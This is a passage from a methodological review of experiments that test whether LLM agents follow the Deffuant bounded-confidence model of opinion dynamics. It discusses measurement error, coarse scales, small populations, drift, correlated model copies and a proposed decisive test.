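Here sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A post identical to the text in favour scores 1 minus the similarity of the two reference texts, which is 0.8 if their similarity is 0.2 but only 0.5 if it is 0.5. When Probine and colleagues reworded the reference texts, the new scores correlated strongly with the old ones, but their scale changed. Researchers therefore have to express a bound as a share of the range opinions can cover before they compare it with the model's thresholds.

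In an appendix, Probine and colleagues check the scores against human judgement. They took 100 random posts by Llama 3.1 agents from the early part of their data on climate change. Several of the researchers rated how far each post agreed that humans cause climate change, on a five-point scale. The ratings correlated moderately with the scores. The scores identified the most supportive posts accurately but were noisier for sceptical ones. This makes a bound harder to detect, because the widest disagreements always involve a sceptical post. The check also covers only one model and one topic.

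When Dhayalkar repeated a measurement based on token probabilities, the result changed by less than 0.005. These probability-based scores correlated at 0.90 with the numbers that Llama wrote and at 0.87 with those that Mistral wrote. The method can score an answer to a direct question but not a post. If a model's token probabilities are not available, researchers could ask it the same question many times and average the answers. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.02.

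Scoring errors can make a sharp bound look gradual. If the errors in two agents' scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Agents whose scores are 0.3 apart could easily hold opinions that are 0.16 or 0.44 apart. With a true bound of 0.3, influence would seem to fade as the measured gap grew from roughly 0.16 to 0.44.

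### Coarse and uneven scales

Many experiments use five stances, which are 0.25 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. With any bound from 0.25 up to 0.5, only agents with the same or adjacent stances can influence each other, so the experiment can't tell these bounds apart. The predicted switch from two large clusters to one, near 0.26, falls at the edge of this band. Finer scales narrow the band, but the switch still falls inside it:

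| Number of levels | Distance between levels | Bounds that look the same as 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.30 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.26 to 0.27 |

On an opinion scale with seven or eleven levels, the same observations would fit both a bound that leads to two camps and one that leads to a single large cluster. On a five-level scale with a bound of 0.24, a Deffuant population would keep all five opinions instead of forming the two clusters predicted for opinions spread evenly over a continuous scale.

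*The sensitivity of the Deffuant model to measurement error* (Carpentras and Quayle, 2021) reports simulations in which rounding the starting opinions to four or more levels hardly changed the model's predictions. This is weak evidence that coarse scales are harmless in LLM studies, because the simulations let opinions take any value after the start, whereas most LLM studies round every new opinion. On a five-level scale, for example, agents at 0.25 and 0.50 cannot record a compromise at 0.375. The simulations also covered only about 200 meetings among 200 agents, too few to show the final clusters.

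Rounding can make an agent seem to ignore a nearby peer and respond to a distant one, which is the opposite of a confidence bound. Suppose an agent at 0 always closes a fifth of the gap between its opinion and a peer's. A peer at 0.5 moves it to 0.1, which rounds to 0, and a peer at 1 moves it to 0.2, which rounds to 0.25.

Another problem is that rating labels give an order but no distances, as Carpentras and Quayle (2023) explain in *The psychometric house-of-mirrors*. "Strongly agree" is more positive than "somewhat agree", but nobody knows by how much. They built two scales of trust in science from the same survey, each averaging three questions. People who scored 10 on the first scale scored about 7 on the second, although the two scales matched at lower scores. In their 2021 simulations, a mismatch of this size led to an average prediction error of 18%, compared with about 5% from the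 random order of meetings alone.

Suppose the five stances really lie at 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 1, and the bound is 0.3. Each outermost stance is close enough to its neighbour for influence, but the neutral stance is 0.35 from both of its neighbours. A researcher who spaces the stances evenly would record all four gaps as 0.25 and find influence across only two of them. On average, influence at this distance would seem half as strong as it is within the bound, so the sharp bound would look soft.

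### Small populations and few runs

Theorists have mostly studied the switch near 0.26 in populations of thousands, while many LLM experiments have 12 to 60 agents. In a small population, chance can leave a gap in the starting opinions that nobody can bridge. If n agents start at random points between 0 and 1, the chance of a gap wider than ε between two adjacent opinions is about

(n − 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ

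when this number is small. For a bound of 0.3, it is 15% with 12 agents and less than 0.1% with 30. So about one in seven populations of 12 would be split from the start, at a bound that leads to one large cluster in a big population. With 30 or 60 agents such gaps are rare, but the order of meetings still matters.

Researchers can allow for this by simulating the Deffuant model with the same number of agents, starting opinions and network as in their experiment. They also need many runs. In *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus*, Fortunato used 500 to 1,000 runs for each bound and population size. Probine and colleagues tested their equations on eight runs for each model and topic. If half of all runs lead to consensus, the share in a sample of eight has a 95% margin of error of about 35 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a sample of 500. When Fadel and colleagues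 ran each combination of model, topic and network three times and sorted the outcomes into five types, all three runs had the same type of outcome in only 8 of 36 combinations.

### Drift and reminders

Drift can remove strong disagreement before a confidence bound has time to affect opinions. With the drift that Probine and colleagues fitted for Gemma 3 on climate change, two groups starting at opposite ends of the scale would come within 0.3 of each other after four of a run's ten or so steps, even if they were unconnected. In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, 62% to 69% of the groups' total loss of variance happened by the second of ten rounds.

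The data on the early steps have problems too. Probine and colleagues showed each agent up to ten posts drawn at random from everything its neighbours had written so far, but fitted equations that used the neighbours' current opinions. If an agent read a post its neighbour had written at 0.2, and the neighbour had since moved to 0.5, the equations would use the wrong distance. When an agent wrote nothing during a time step, its previous score carried over, as if it had read its neighbours' posts and ignored them. To estimate a bound, researchers need to record which posts each agent read and score the agent immediately before and after reading them.

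Reminders of an assigned stance can also make agents appear to ignore distant opinions. Probine and colleagues told each agent that this stance was its "stable perspective", so an agent that keeps its opinion after reading an opponent's post may only be following instructions. Running the same discussion without reminders would show how much the reminders matter. The stubbornness measured in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* could also come from its prompts.

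### Thirty copies are not thirty individuals

Most LLM populations consist of copies of one model. This suits the Deffuant model, which gives every agent the same ε and μ, but it means that 30 agents provide much less evidence than 30 people would. If the agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, n agents are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 30 agents are worth about 4.4.

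Copies of a model may all move the same way because they find the same argument convincing, which a researcher could mistake for influence between them. They may also all reject the same side of one topic, which could look like a confidence bound if researchers test only that topic. Adding agents doesn't solve this, so researchers need to vary the topics and models as well. Mixing models may help less than expected, though. Fadel and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which gave the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance, especially the more accurate models.

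### Which models researchers have tested

The most detailed measurements come from small open models. Dhayalkar used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Probine et al. and Fadel et al. used models with 4 to 8 billion. Several population experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or early versions of Gemini, all now well behind the best models.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested the models closest to the current frontier, running small discussions among much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The studies discussed here do not report how a single message's influence on either of these two models changes with the distance between the message's opinion and the model's.

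Newer models may respond differently. Llama 3.1 gave very little weight to its neighbours in the fits by Probine and colleagues, who suggest its age may be the reason. More recent training may teach models to give more weight to the conversation and less to a stance they learned earlier. If so, current models would be more open to influence, but that wouldn't show whether they have a confidence bound.

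### A decisive test

A better experiment would first measure how single agents respond and then use the results to predict what populations do. It could work like this:

1. Run the agents without peers. They should write as many statements as in the main experiment, but nobody else should read them. Fadel and colleagues used the same first-round texts for the isolated agents and the groups, so later differences could not come from the starting point. Researchers should then choose topics on which isolated agents keep their opinions.
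2. Measure influence at each distance. With opinions in steps of 0.05, there are 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of agent and peer. Ten topics and ten repeats would take 44,100 exchanges, fewer than Dhayalkar's 73,080. The peer should give reasons, as in a real discussion. Each distance should occur in several parts of the scale, so that resistance at the extremes doesn't look like a bound.
3. Fit ε and μ. A rule with a sharp cut-off should predict responses on new topics better than one in which influence fades gradually or stays constant. If the cut-off falls between 0.25 and 0.30, the researchers need finer steps there, because this interval contains the switch near 0.26.
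4. Predict the clusters before running any populations. The researchers would simulate the Deffuant model on networks they had not used before, then run LLM agents on the same networks. Agents should meet in pairs, since the Hegselmann–Krause rule makes different predictions for groups. Half of the runs should allow rewiring. With a bound of 0.3, the model predicts one large cluster on a fixed network, but possibly two if agents readily cut ties.
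5. Compare the predictions with those of a drift-only model, in which every agent changes its opinion as it did in isolation and ignores its neighbours.

For the fourth step, researchers could use a measure from *Opinion groups formation and dynamics* (2012), which tracks the shares of the population in the largest and second-largest groups. These shares clearly change when a second camp forms but are barely affected by a few stray agents.

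For the last step, researchers could test competing models on the same runs, as Savcisens and colleagues did. The starting opinions must be ones for which these models predict different outcomes. Suppose the measured bound is 0.3, isolated agents keep their opinions, and the population starts as two equal camps on a fixed, connected network:

| Model | Camps at 0.4 and 0.6 | Camps at 0.2 and 0.8 |
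|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | Merge | Stay apart |
| Averaging at any distance | Merge | Merge |
| Drift only | Stay apart | Stay apart |

Researchers need both starting points to detect a confidence bound. If they ran only the distant camps and the camps stayed apart, the agents might have a bound or might ignore everybody. If they ran only the close camps and the camps merged, the agents might have a bound or might respond to opinions at any distance.
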